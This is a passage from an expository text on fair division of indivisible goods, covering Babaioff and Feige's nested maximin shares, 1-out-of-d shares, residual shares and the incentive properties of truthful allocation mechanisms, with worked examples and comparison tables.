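For three or more agents, the list has to leave out enough partitions to prevent such clashes while keeping the share high. Babaioff and Feige propose a list based on a simple pattern. Imagine the positions in a row, from the most valuable good to the least. For n agents, where n is at least three, the designer forms each partition as follows:

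1. Cut the row into a head and a tail.
2. Cut the head into n consecutive blocks and give them to bundles 1 to n, starting with the best positions. Each of the first n − 3 blocks contains exactly one position, while the last three can have any length and may be empty.
3. Cut the tail into n consecutive blocks, any of which may be empty, and give them out in the opposite order. Bundle n gets the best positions in the tail and bundle 1 the worst.

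The nested share is the highest score the agent can get from any partition of this kind. It is called nested because each bundle lies inside the gap left by the previous one. With three agents, the row is 1…1, 2…2, 3…3, 2…2, 1…1, where each number is the bundle that gets that position.

The picking orders 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 from the earlier table both follow this pattern. Each gave one of that table's two agents her MMS, but no order in the table gave both agents theirs. The nested share does give both their MMS, because each agent uses whichever partition is best for her. Round robin is not nested, since its order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 starts again from bundle 1 in the tail.

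Sometimes the pattern rules out the best split. Babaioff and Feige give an example with four agents and ten goods, which one agent values at 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The total is 20, and she can split the goods into four bundles worth 5 each (3+2, 3+2, 2+2+1 and 2+2+1), so her MMS is 5.

A nested partition can secure her 4. The first four goods go in separate bundles, and the rest are added from the inside out. Bundle 4 gets the next two goods and bundle 3 the two after those, so both are worth 6. Bundles 2 and 1 then each get one of the last two goods, so both are worth 3+1 = 4.

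No nested partition secures her 5. All four bundles would have to be worth exactly 5, which is odd, so each would need exactly one of the four goods with odd values. These goods are in positions 1, 2, 9 and 10, at the two ends of the row. If bundle 1 has positions from both ends, it contains at least two of them. If it has positions from only one end, it can contain just the first or just the last position, and is then worth 3 or 1. Her nested share is therefore 4, or 4/5 of her MMS.

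A computer can find the best nested partition without checking every one, which would take too long when there are many agents. It tests whether the agent can reach a target amount by filling in a table. For each i and j, the table gives the fewest goods from the bottom of the ranking that she needs to complete bundles 1 to i when their head blocks use up the top j goods. The computer fills in each row from the one above it. Every bundle consists of at most two blocks, so the share has only about m⁴ possible values, where m is the number of goods, and the computer can run a binary search over them.

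### Why three agents' claims never clash

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all rank the goods in the same order. Each has a best nested split, and the three splits may differ. In the nine-good grid, the problem arose when every row shared a good with every column, so that all nine pairs of bundles overlapped. With two nested splits, there is always at least one pair of bundles, one from each split, that have no good in common.

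Alice's split cuts the row of goods in at most four places, and so does Bob's. Together, the cuts divide the row into at most nine stretches. All the goods in a stretch belong to one of Alice's bundles and one of Bob's, so each stretch accounts for only one overlapping pair. The first and last stretches account for the same pair, because the goods at both ends of the row belong to Alice's bundle 1 and Bob's bundle 1. At most eight of the nine pairs therefore overlap, so at least one of Alice's bundles has no good in common with one of Bob's.

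Babaioff and Feige use this gap to show that all three agents can receive their shares. Each agent accepts every bundle in her own split. She also accepts at least one bundle in anyone else's, because the best of three bundles is worth at least a third of her total and her share is at most a third.

Suppose Alice accepts two of Bob's bundles. Carol takes one of Bob's bundles that she accepts, Alice takes a remaining bundle that she accepts, and Bob gets the third. The same argument works for any other pair of agents, which leaves the case where each agent accepts exactly one bundle in each other agent's split.

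Now suppose Alice rejects one of Bob's bundles, X, and X has no good in common with one of her own bundles, Y. Let Z be everything outside X and Y. Alice's other two bundles were together worth at least twice her share, and removing X from them costs her less than one share, so she accepts Z as well as Y. What happens next depends on Carol:

- If Carol accepts X, she takes it. Bob then chooses between Y and Z, which together contain his two other bundles, so at least one of them meets his share. Alice gets the other.
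- If Carol rejects X, Bob takes it. To Carol, X is worth less than a third of the total, so she accepts the better of Y and Z. Alice again gets the other.

In the remaining case, every bundle an agent rejects overlaps all three of her own. The two non-overlapping bundles found by the interval count must then be the one of Bob's that Alice accepts and the one of Alice's that Bob accepts. The same holds for the other pairs of agents. If Bob and Carol accept different bundles in Alice's split, they can take those and leave her the third, and the same solution works for Bob's or Carol's split. Otherwise, each split contains one bundle that both other agents accept, and no two of these three bundles overlap. Each agent takes the one from her own split, and any leftover goods can go to anyone.

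The agents need not really rank the goods alike, because the reduction by Bouveret and Lemaître carries the result over to any rankings.

In the nine-good grid, all three agents have a nested share of 38, from the partition (1,7,8,9), (2,3), (4,5,6). This is 2 less than their MMS of 40, but the allocator can guarantee all three agents their nested share, which it cannot do with the MMS.

### From many agents down to three

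With more than three agents, the allocator first satisfies the extra ones. He puts the best good in a bin and adds goods from the bottom of the ranking, worst first, until some agent finds that the bin meets her nested share. That agent then takes the bin and leaves.

This does no harm to the others. Each of them also has a best split in which bundle 1 consists of the best good and some goods from the bottom. None of them accepted the bin before its last good went in, so bundle 1 in each of their splits must contain at least as many goods from the bottom as the allocator used. Their other n − 1 bundles therefore lose no goods and form a nested split for n − 1 agents. Any goods left over from an agent's bundle 1 can go into bundle 2.

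The allocator does the same with the second-best good, then the third-best, until only three agents remain and the interval argument applies. This works because each of the first n − 3 blocks of the head contains one position, so every agent's split starts with the same goods in separate bundles. Babaioff and Feige also define nested shares in which more than three blocks of the head can have any length. These shares are at least as high, but Babaioff and Feige do not determine whether they are feasible.

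### How much of the maximin share remains

Babaioff and Feige prove that the nested share is always at least 2n/(3n − 1) of the MMS. To prove this, it is enough to consider nested partitions that start by placing the n best goods in separate bundles.

Suppose the values are scaled so that the MMS is 1, and let t = 2n/(3n − 1). If the most valuable good is worth at least t, it becomes a bundle, and the remaining goods are divided into n − 1 bundles. The MMS for these is still at least 1, because removing one good leaves at least n − 1 bundles of the best split intact. The nth and (n + 1)th most valuable goods can also form a bundle if they are together worth at least t. Some bundle in the best split contains two of the top n + 1 goods, and those two are worth at least as much as this pair, so the MMS for the rest is still at least 1 after the pair is removed.

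If neither step is possible, the good in position n + 1 is worth less than t/2. Place the n best goods in separate bundles and fill the bundles from the last to the first, stopping each time one reaches t. Every good added is worth less than t/2, so none of these bundles is worth more than 3t/2, which is 3n/(3n − 1). The total is at least n, so the first bundle gets at least

n − (n − 1) × 3n/(3n − 1) = 2n/(3n − 1) = t

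and every bundle reaches the target.

This fraction is 5/7 for five agents (about 71 per cent), 20/29 for ten (69 per cent), and barely above 2/3 for a hundred. For three and four agents, Babaioff and Feige prove a better bound of 4/5. For four agents, they show that it is enough to consider 14 goods, then use a computer optimization program to search for the valuation with the lowest nested share. The search finds none below 4/5, and the ten-good example shows that the bound is exact. Researchers already knew that four agents could always get 4/5 of their MMS, and the nested share gave them the first fast method for finding such an allocation.

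The guarantee drops once there are five agents. Suppose one of them values two goods at 4, eight goods at 3 and four goods at 2. She can make one bundle of 4+4 and four of 3+3+2, so her MMS is 8. A nested partition for five agents must put the two best goods in separate bundles. To raise both bundles above 6, she has to add goods from the bottom of the ranking, which uses up all four goods worth 2. The eight goods worth 3 are then left for three bundles, so one bundle has at most two goods, worth at most 6 in total. Her nested share is therefore no more than 3/4 of her MMS.

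Babaioff and Feige extend such examples to more agents, using goods of many different sizes. In the best nested partition, most bundles are worth 3/2, but the bundle with the most valuable good is worth only 1. Other partitions spread the value more evenly, so the MMS is close to 3/2. The worst case for the nested share therefore falls to 2/3 as the number of agents grows.

### What is possible without the demand for honesty

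An allocator who knows the true values can ignore incentives and look for an allocation that gives everyone a large fraction of her MMS. When Babaioff and Feige introduced nested shares, the best fraction known to be possible for any number n of agents was 3/4 + 1/(12n). *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025) raised it to 10/13, about 77 per cent, and Huang and Zhou then raised it to 7/9, about 78 per cent.

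Huang and Zhou also give a fast algorithm that doesn't need anyone's MMS as input. It first sets each agent's target to her proportional share and tries to give everyone a bundle worth at least 7/9 of her target. If some agents end up without a bundle, their targets must have been above their MMS, so the algorithm lowers those targets and starts again. No target ever falls below the agent's MMS.

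Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, prove that for every fraction below 1, if there are enough agents, some allocation gives every agent at least that fraction of her MMS. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, independently prove the same result and give polynomial-time algorithms for finding such allocations.

Feige and Grinberg's proof is easiest to follow when every good is worth a substantial part of the MMS to everyone and there are only a few types of goods. They round the values down to a limited number of levels, so each agent loses a small fraction of her MMS. This limits how many different valuations are possible, so with enough agents, many must have the same one. The allocator starts from a split that gives every agent in the largest group with identical valuations her MMS.

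The allocator must then serve the agents outside this group. Feige and Grinberg show that any two agents' best splits can be grouped into blocks of bundles so that matching blocks contain the same number of goods of each type. The blocks stay small however many agents there are. The allocator can therefore take one block from the large group's split, rearrange its goods into bundles that suit another agent, and leave the rest of the split alone. A few agents may still have nothing at the end, but enough of the remaining bundles suit them. The full proof also covers small goods and many types.

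The fraction cannot reach 1, because for large n the counterexamples by Ezra and Garbuz leave at least one agent short by a fraction on the order of 1/(log n)². However, an earlier paper by Feige and Grinberg, *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* (2026), shows that all but about (log n)² of the agents can get their full MMS.

The table compares these results with two self-maximizing shares: the nested share and the residual maximin share, which takes into account that other agents may already have taken bundles. The figures for the residual share come from *Residual Maximin Share* (Qin, 2026), which proved that Akrami and colleagues' lower bounds are exact.

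| Number of agents | Best fraction of the MMS known to be possible | Proved upper limit | Nested share in the worst case | Residual share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11/12 | 39/40 | between 4/5 and 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 20/21 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 7/9 | below 1 | between 5/7 and 3/4 | 5/7 |
| 6 | 7/9 | below 1 | between 12/17 and 3/4 | 5/7 |
| Very many | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 2/3 | approaches 2/3 |

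For four agents, the nested share matches the best guarantee known when incentives are ignored. With five or more agents, it is lower than that guarantee, and the gap grows to about a third of the MMS.

### What stands in the way of a larger share

The self-maximizing requirement alone does not explain this gap. Babaioff and Feige's Theorem 2 repairs any feasible share, turning it into a feasible, self-maximizing one that is at least as high. Applied to 7/9 of the MMS, the repair gives a share worth at least 7/9 of the MMS for any number of agents. With enough agents, it gives one worth almost the whole MMS. But nobody knows a fast way to compute these repaired shares. Babaioff and Feige left open how large a share can be if it must be feasible, self-maximizing and quick to compute. For large numbers of agents, nobody appears to have improved on the nested share's 2/3.

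The residual share is feasible and self-maximizing, but it is hard to compute and can be smaller than the nested share. Suppose three agents divide six goods that one of them values at 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Her MMS is 4, and the nested order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 secures it. Her residual share is only 3, because another agent might take the three small goods, leaving two agents to split three goods worth 3 each, and one of them would get only one good.

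In the ten-good example with four agents, by contrast, the nested share is only 4, while the residual share is 5, because whatever bundles worth 4 or less the others take, the agent can still make enough bundles worth at least 5 from the rest. Neither share dominates the other, so which contract an agent prefers depends on her values.

*Polynomial Algorithms for Simultaneous Share-Based and Envy-Based Guarantees* (Akrami, Ashuri and Mehlhorn, 2026) comes close to a computable version of the residual share. It defines an amount that a computer can find in about m² steps. This amount never exceeds the residual share, so it is feasible. It is also at least 2n/(3n − 1) of the anyprice share. The nested share guarantees the same fraction in general, but of the MMS, which is never higher than the anyprice share. However, an amount below a self-maximizing share need not be self-maximizing, as the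 fixed fractions of the MMS show. An allocator would need a separate proof for this amount before promising agents that truthful reporting secures the best guarantee.

The same work shows that this approach leaves little room for improvement, because with three or more agents it is NP-hard to find any number between the minimum EFX share and the residual share. The difficulty comes from very large numbers. If values are small whole numbers and there are few agents, an algorithm can give everyone her exact residual share in a reasonable time.

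Babaioff and Feige suggest that an allocator guarantee the nested share and separately announce that he will try to give everyone her MMS. He can run any number of allocation algorithms, including Huang and Zhou's, and discard any result that leaves someone below her nested share. If none remains, he uses the procedure that always delivers the nested shares. Guaranteeing a larger share would protect each agent better, but it would leave him fewer allocations to choose from, and he might have to reject one that is worth more to the agents in total.

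## How does a share based on the ranking of bundles compare?

Babaioff and Feige lower the maximin share (MMS) by limiting which splits of the goods count. Another way to lower it is to allow every split but require more bundles. An agent's 1-out-of-d share is the MMS she would have if there were d agents, where d is larger than the real number n:

1-out-of-d share = the maximum, over all splits (A₁, …, A_d) of the goods, of min { v(A₁), …, v(A_d) }

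The goods still go to only n people. The agent who divides six goods with two others values them at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, so her MMS is 10. Her best split into four bundles is 9, 7, 6+1 and 4+3, so her 1-out-of-4 share is 7. Her 1-out-of-5 share is only 4. Raising d never raises the share, because merging two bundles in a split into d + 1 bundles gives a split into d bundles whose worst bundle is at least as good.

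The ℓ-out-of-d share is a more general version, in which the agent splits the goods into d bundles and receives the ℓ least valuable ones. If she values four goods at 1 and a fifth at 0.1, her 1-out-of-5 share is 0.1, but her 2-out-of-5 share is 1.1. Moshe Babaioff, Noam Nisan and Inbal Talgam-Cohen introduced this version for agents with unequal claims.

### The case for more bundles

Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi, in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods (Extended Abstract)*, object that a fixed fraction of the MMS depends too much on exact numbers. In their example, Alice is one of three agents and values four goods at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her best split is 30+39, 40 and 41, so her MMS is 40. An allocator who promises her 3/4 of that may give her only the good worth 30. If she values the third good at 40.01 instead, her MMS rises to 40.01, the promise rises to slightly more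 than 30, and the first good is no longer enough. Her value for the first good and her ranking of all sixteen bundles have not changed.

Her 1-out-of-4 share is 30 in both cases, because the best split puts each good in its own bundle, and the first good remains acceptable. An agent can find her best split into d bundles just by comparing bundles, so if her numbers change but her ranking of bundles doesn't, the same bundles remain acceptable.

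A small change in values can still affect which bundles meet the share if it reverses the order of two bundles. If two agents divide six goods worth 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, the 1-out-of-3 share is 10, and the bundle 6+3+1 just meets it. Suppose the good worth 6 falls to 5.99 and the one worth 4 rises to 4.01. That bundle is now worth 9.99 and no longer meets the share, but this hardly affects the agent, whose guarantee is still 10. By contrast, Alice's guarantee under the 3/4 promise jumps from 30 to 39. Jumps like this also give agents a reason to lie about their values when the promise is a fraction of the MMS.

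### Why lying does not help

The 1-out-of-d share gives no such reason, by Babaioff and Feige's argument for the MMS with d bundles in place of n. Whatever the agent reports, all d bundles in the split that is best under her report are acceptable, and at least one of them is truly worth no more than her true share. For the ℓ-out-of-d share, the same argument applies to every combination of ℓ bundles from the split.

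Feige and Grinberg note that the 1-out-of-d share is also called the "ordinal MMS", but it is generally not an ordinal maximin share, which comes from partitions into n parts rather than d. For example, with two agents and four goods, the 1-out-of-3 share is 0 for values 1, 1, 0 and 0, it is 1 if all four goods are worth 1, and it is 2 for values 2, 2, 1 and 1. An ordinal maximin share could be 0 in the first case only if every partition on its list kept the two best goods together. Of these partitions, (1,2), (3,4) gives 2 when all the goods are worth 1, which is too high, and the others give at most 1 for values 2, 2, 1 and 1, which is too low.

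### How many bundles are enough?

An allocator can meet these guarantees more easily when d is larger. With three or more agents, he cannot always meet them at d = n. Budish proposed d = n + 1 and showed how to achieve it by adding a few extra goods. Nobody knows whether it is always possible without the extra goods.

Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi (2019) took a first step in *Envy-free Matchings in Bipartite Graphs and their Applications to Fair Division*, proving that d = 2n − 2 is enough. They use a method called Lone Divider, in which one agent splits the goods into as many bundles as there are agents, all acceptable to her. The allocator gives some of the bundles to agents who accept them, making sure that no agent left without a bundle would have accepted any of those given away. The remaining agents repeat the procedure with the remaining goods.

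With smaller d, the procedure can get stuck. Suppose there are four agents and d = 5, and one agent values five goods at 0.9 each and five at 0.1 each. She can make five bundles worth 1 each, so her share is 1. If the first divider takes all five small goods, worth 0.5 to her in total, the five goods worth 0.9 each remain for three agents. An acceptable bundle needs two of these goods, so three bundles would need six.

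Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by requiring every bundle to contain exactly one of the n best goods. They prove that d = ⌊3n/2⌋ is enough under this requirement. More generally, some allocation always gives everyone her ℓ-out-of-⌊(ℓ + 1/2)n⌋ share. For an even number of agents, this share is at most 2/3 of the proportional share when ℓ = 1, 4/5 when ℓ = 2 and 6/7 when ℓ = 3. A larger ℓ can therefore help when there are many small goods. In simulations with ℓ of at least 2 and about 20 or more goods per agent, these shares exceeded the largest fraction of the MMS that researchers could guarantee at the time.

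Later work on ℓ = 1 brought d much closer to n:

| Source | Value of d that is always enough |
|---|---|
| Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi | 2n − 2 |
| Hosseini and colleagues | ⌊3n/2⌋ |
| *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* | 4⌈n/3⌉ |
| Ezra and Garbuz | n plus a number of order √(n log n) |
| Feige and Grinberg | n plus a number of order (log n)² |

The guarantee in *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* (2023) still required about n/3 extra bundles. Ezra and Garbuz were the first to show that the number of extra bundles can shrink to a negligible fraction of n, and Feige and Grinberg proved the best general bound for large n.

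Feige and Grinberg's approach is easiest to follow when every good is large. Each agent starts with a fraction 1/d of every bundle in her best split. Together, the n agents claim only a fraction n/d of the top k goods, for every k. The allocator turns these fractions into whole bundles in about log n rounds. Each round can slightly overload some part of the ranking, and the unclaimed goods cover the excess.

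Budish's d = n + 1 is enough for three agents, since ⌊9/2⌋ = 4. *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* (Schwerdtfeger, 2026) proves that it is also enough for four agents, with a proof checked by the program Lean. Schwerdtfeger also requires each bundle to contain exactly one of the four best goods. The hardest case is when an agent's best split puts these goods in two bundles, two in each. He separates each pair and uses the agent's other three bundles to make up the missing value. With more agents, there can be more such pairs, and this method may no longer be enough. For five agents, the bounds in the table give d = 7, while Budish's proposal is d = 6.

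### Filling bags from both ends

These existence results do not always give a fast procedure, because computing an agent's exact 1-out-of-d share is NP-hard. For ℓ = 1, Hosseini and colleagues give a fast algorithm that secures every agent at least her 1-out-of-⌈3n/2⌉ share, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose all the agents rank the goods alike and each has a target amount. The allocator fills one bag at a time, as he does for the extra agents under nested shares. He puts in the best remaining good, then adds goods from the bottom of the ranking until the bag meets some agent's target. Here he repeats this until every agent has a bag.

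To set an agent's target, the algorithm runs the same steps on n imaginary copies of her and finds the highest target at which all n copies get a bag. Hosseini and colleagues give this example with three agents:

| Values of the six goods | Target | Bundle received |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 12, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 7+4+2 = 13 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 1 | 10 | 7+4 = 11 |

The first agent cannot have a target of 10, because her imaginary copies would fill one bag with the good worth 10 and another with 8+1+2, leaving only 6+3 = 9 for the third.

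*Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* proves that the targets are high enough by using a 1999 result on filling bins. If D bags can be filled to a given level, this method fills at least 2/3 × (D − 1) bags to that level. An agent can fill ⌈3n/2⌉ bags to the level of her 1-out-of-⌈3n/2⌉ share, so the method fills at least n − 2/3 bags, and therefore at least n because the number of bags is whole. Her target is therefore at least as high as that share. The real run also succeeds because a bag closes as soon as anyone accepts it, so the goods remaining for an agent who is still waiting always include those left at the same stage of her own trial run.

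The targets are ordinal maximin shares. Each bag contains exactly one good from the top of the ranking and a block from the bottom, with the worst block in the first bag, so the bags form a nested partition. The targets are therefore self-maximizing. The nested share allows these partitions and others, so it is never below the target. With three or more agents, this makes the nested share at least the 1-out-of-⌈3n/2⌉ share.

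### Nested shares against extra bundles

With d closer to n, either share can be larger. The 1-out-of-d share's main weakness is that it can be zero even when the MMS is positive. Suppose two agents divide two goods, and one of the agents values each good at 1. Her MMS is 1, but any split into three bundles leaves one empty, so her 1-out-of-3 share is 0 and the allocator may give her nothing. Babaioff and Feige therefore point out that the 1-out-of-d share does not approximate the MMS at all, while the nested share is always more than 2/3 of it.

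| Agents | Values of the goods | MMS | Nested share | 1-out-of-(n + 1) share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9, 7, 6, 4, 3, 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 20, 11, 9, 8, 7, 5 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | six 4s, twenty-four 3s, twelve 2s | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The last row shows that extra bundles sometimes reduce an agent's share less than nesting does. It combines three copies of the earlier five-agent example, and nesting again limits the agent to 6. But she can make sixteen bundles worth at least 7 each: six of 4+3, six of 3+2+2 and four of 3+3+3.

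Nobody has proved that fifteen agents can always receive their 1-out-of-16 shares. But if the numbers of agents and goods grow in proportion, the agent can make one extra bundle for every fifteen agents. For large n, that is far more than the (log n)² or so extra bundles that Feige and Grinberg need. An allocator can then guarantee her a 1-out-of-d share of 7, while her nested share is still 6.

Both kinds of share require only comparisons between bundles, but the nested share requires far fewer. With 100 goods, nested partitions involve at most about 10⁸ different bundles, while any of the roughly 10³⁰ bundles could matter for the 1-out-of-d share. An agent may also find it impractical to compute her exact 1-out-of-d share and check that the allocator has kept his promise.

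Comparisons can also be enough for an allocator who aims at a fraction of the MMS. Lin and colleagues show that an allocator can reach their near-full fractions for large numbers of agents just by asking agents which of two bundles they prefer. The number of questions grows only logarithmically with the number of goods. An allocator without numerical values therefore doesn't need 1-out-of-d shares, although a fraction of the MMS would still be a poor contract to offer agents who might lie.

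Neither share is more robust than the other in Hosseini and colleagues' sense, because the nested share also depends only on the agent's ranking of bundles. Alice's nested share is 40 before the change and 40.01 after it, and the good worth 30 is unacceptable in both cases. Both shares are also self-maximizing, so neither guarantee can jump when values change slightly.

Extra bundles have a clearer advantage when groups of people share what they receive. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2024) give an example in *Ordinal Maximin Guarantees for Group Fair Division*. Two groups of three people divide three goods. Each person values two of the goods at 1 and the third at 0, and each member of a group values a different pair. Everyone's MMS, computed for two bundles, is 1. But one group gets at most one good, which is worthless to one of its members, so no division gives everyone a positive fraction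 of their MMS. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that, for groups of any size, everyone can still receive their 1-out-of-d share if d is large enough. For two groups of five people each, the smallest d that always works is 4.

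## Does a self-maximizing share make truth-telling a best response in an actual procedure?

A self-maximizing share does not, in general, make truth-telling a best response. It ensures only that no false report improves the worst bundle the guarantee allows. An agent who knows how a particular procedure works and what the others will report may still get a better bundle by lying. For this reason, Babaioff and Frosh (2026) describe share guarantees as a weaker form of incentive protection in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*.

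### A profitable lie in round robin

Suppose two agents divide goods a, b, c and d by round robin, and agent 1 picks first. She values the goods at 10, 9, 1 and 0. Agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If both report truthfully, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, agent 1 takes c and agent 2 gets d. Agent 1's bundle is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to her.

Agent 2 ranks good a last, so agent 1 can leave it until later without losing it. Suppose she swaps her values for a and b, reporting 9 for a and 10 for b. Agent 1 then gets b, agent 2 gets c, agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets d. The lie raises the value of agent 1's bundle from 11 to 19, the most any two goods can be worth to her.

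Lying doesn't change her guarantee, so the share gives her no reason to lie, although round robin does. With two agents and four goods, the round-robin share is the total value of an agent's second- and fourth-best goods, which is 9 + 0 = 9 under either report. Under both reports, a bundle is acceptable exactly when it contains a or b. The worst acceptable bundle is therefore b alone, whose true value to her is 9.

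The same lie can also hurt her. If agent 2 ranks the goods a, c, b, d, agent 1 gets a and b, worth 19, by reporting truthfully, but b and c, worth 10, by lying. She therefore needs to know something about agent 2's report to be confident that lying will help her.

An agent can gain from the same kind of lie in cut-and-choose, even though the procedure gives both agents their full maximin share (MMS), which is self-maximizing. A cutter who values six goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1 can guarantee herself 15 by offering 9+6 against the rest. If she knows that the chooser wants only the good she values at 1, she can offer that good against the other five and keep 29. In their 2016 work on truthful mechanisms, Amanatidis and colleagues point out that a cutter who knows the chooser's values can compute her best cut by solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items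 that fits within a limit.

### Whom the share protects

Babaioff and Feige say that under a self-maximizing share, an agent can do no better than to report the truth if she knows the goods and her own values, but not what the others want. This assumes that all she knows about the allocation algorithm is that it gives every agent at least her share according to the reports, and that she judges each report by the worst bundle it could bring her.

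Truthful reporting may not be the best response if any of these conditions fails. An agent who knows the algorithm and has beliefs about the other reports can simulate the division and choose the report she expects to do best. An agent who cares about her average outcome may accept a lower guarantee for a good chance of getting more.

Babaioff and Feige prove that this worst case can happen. Let W be the worst bundle that an agent's true report makes acceptable, and suppose nobody else values any of the goods in W. Take any allocation that gives everyone her share, then move all of W to our agent and the rest of her goods to someone else. The others lose nothing they value, so everyone still has an acceptable bundle, and our agent has exactly W.

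Babaioff and Feige note that, with additive values, this can happen to any agent even when the allocator is not hostile and simply maximizes total value among the allocations that give every agent her share. Suppose he promises three agents their nested shares, and agent 1 values six goods at 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, so her share is 10. The other two agents place no value on the goods worth 6 and 4 to her, and value each of the remaining four at 10. Total value is then highest when agent 1 gets only the goods worth 6 and 4, which give her exactly her share.

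If she knew all this, she could report 11 instead of 9 for her best good. The allocator would then give her that good too, for a total of 19. But the lie lowers her guarantee from 10 to 9, because her share is still 10 and her best good now appears to meet it alone. If the other two agents want everything except that good, she may get nothing else, whereas after a truthful report the allocator would have to add another good. A successful lie also works against the allocator's aim, because it moves a good from someone who values it at 10 to someone who values it at 9, reducing the true total from 50 to 49.

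### What full truthfulness would cost

An allocator might prefer a truthful procedure, meaning one in which no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The serial procedure is truthful, but with two agents and 100 goods it guarantees the first picker only 1/50 of her MMS. In 2016, Amanatidis and colleagues proved that with two agents and four or more goods, no deterministic truthful procedure that allocates every good can guarantee each agent more than half of her MMS. That left a wide gap between the best known guarantee and this upper bound.

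In *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2017) prove that, for two agents and m ≥ 2 goods, no deterministic truthful procedure that allocates every good can guarantee more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of the MMS. The serial procedure reaches this limit, so the 1/50 in the example is the best possible guarantee.

Their proof first shows which agent can guarantee herself a given good. Suppose both agents value some good x more than all the others combined, and the procedure gives it to agent 1. If her report stays fixed, agent 2 cannot get x by changing his, since that would have been a profitable lie in the original case. So agent 1's original report gets her x whatever agent 2 reports. Whenever she values x more than everything else combined, her truthful report must therefore get her x too, or she would lie. Amanatidis and colleagues call this *controlling*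 x. The same argument applies to every good, so exactly one agent controls each good.

An agent controls a pair of goods if she gets both whenever she values each of them more than everything outside the pair combined. Such control would make any MMS guarantee impossible. Suppose agent 1 controls a pair and values its goods this highly, while agent 2 values each good in the pair at a million and every other good at 1. Agent 2's MMS is at least a million, but he gets at most the other m − 2 goods, which are worth m − 2 to him.

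Few truthful procedures give neither agent control of a pair. Amanatidis and colleagues show that, when there are three or more goods, all of these procedures use two fixed lists that together contain all the goods, though one list may be empty. Each agent takes her favourite good from her own list, and the rest of that list goes to the other agent.

The limit follows from two cases. If one agent chooses from all m goods and values them equally, she gets one good, while her MMS is ⌊m/2⌋ goods. If both lists contain goods, one has k ≥ m/2 goods. Suppose its owner values each good on it at 1, one good on the other list at k, and everything else at almost nothing. Her MMS is at least k, but if the other agent takes the good worth k, the owner gets little more than 1.

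These procedures depend only on which good each agent likes best, so a designer who insists on this kind of truthfulness gains nothing from numerical values. A self-maximizing contract can guarantee two agents the full MMS, or nearly all of it if the share must be quick to compute. The impossibility result covers two agents and deterministic procedures that hand out every good. For more agents, Amanatidis and colleagues describe a large family of truthful procedures but not all of them. Randomized procedures that are truthful in expectation do better, but Babaioff and Frosh prove that they cannot guarantee two agents more than 2/3 of their MMS.

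### What strategic agents still receive

Agents who know the algorithm may well lie, but in any procedure that delivers a feasible share, an agent who reports truthfully gets at least her guarantee, whatever the others report. Babaioff and Feige therefore call truth-telling a "safe strategy".

This also limits how badly an agent can do when everyone is strategic. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent makes one definite report and none can gain by changing hers alone. If an agent were getting less than her guarantee, she could gain by reporting truthfully. So each agent gets at least her guarantee in every pure equilibrium of a deterministic procedure that delivers a feasible share. The same argument applies to expected values in a randomized procedure if agents care only about their average outcome.

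In the round-robin example, suppose agent 2 values b, c, d and a at 10, 6, 3 and 0. Agent 1's lie and agent 2's true report then form an equilibrium. Agent 1 already gets her two best goods, and once b is gone, agent 2 can do no better than c and d, which are worth 9 to her. If agent 1 had been honest, agent 2 would have received b and d, worth 13. The lie leaves agent 2 with 4 less, but she still gets more than her guarantee of 6.

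The argument applies to any report that secures something, whether or not the share is self-maximizing, so in equilibrium an agent gets at least the best implied guarantee that any report could give her. With a self-maximizing share, she can secure that much by reporting truthfully, whereas under a promise of 3/4 of the MMS she may have to find the right lie.

Some algorithms have no pure equilibrium, but Babaioff and Feige show that every feasible share has at least one procedure with one. The agents report in turn, each seeing all earlier reports. The allocator then uses a fixed rule, announced in advance, to choose among the allocations that give everyone an acceptable bundle. The last agent can work out her best report, the agent before her can predict that choice, and so on back to the first. No agent ends up below her guarantee, since each could have secured it by telling the truth.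 But working out these strategies may take far too long in practice.

Babaioff and Feige add that such results are much harder to prove for envy-based fairness standards. An agent who switches to truthful reporting can guarantee the value of her own bundle, but she may prefer an equilibrium in which she gets more and still envies someone else.

### Are worst-case incentives too weak?

Researchers have already argued over a similar standard in cake-cutting, the division of a single good that people can cut anywhere. Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler assumed that a player lies only if lying increases the amount she is guaranteed. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019) report in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* that Chen and colleagues called the resulting condition "strikingly weak" and that a very large class of procedures satisfies it.

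Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, prove that no lie has a better worst case than the truth in a lottery over indivisible goods that gives every agent at least her proportional share on average. An agent who reports truthfully always gets at least 1/n of her total value in expectation. If she lies and all the others report her true values, each of them gets at least 1/n by those values, which leaves her at most 1/n. This property is easy to satisfy because it follows from proportionality, without any separate design for incentives.

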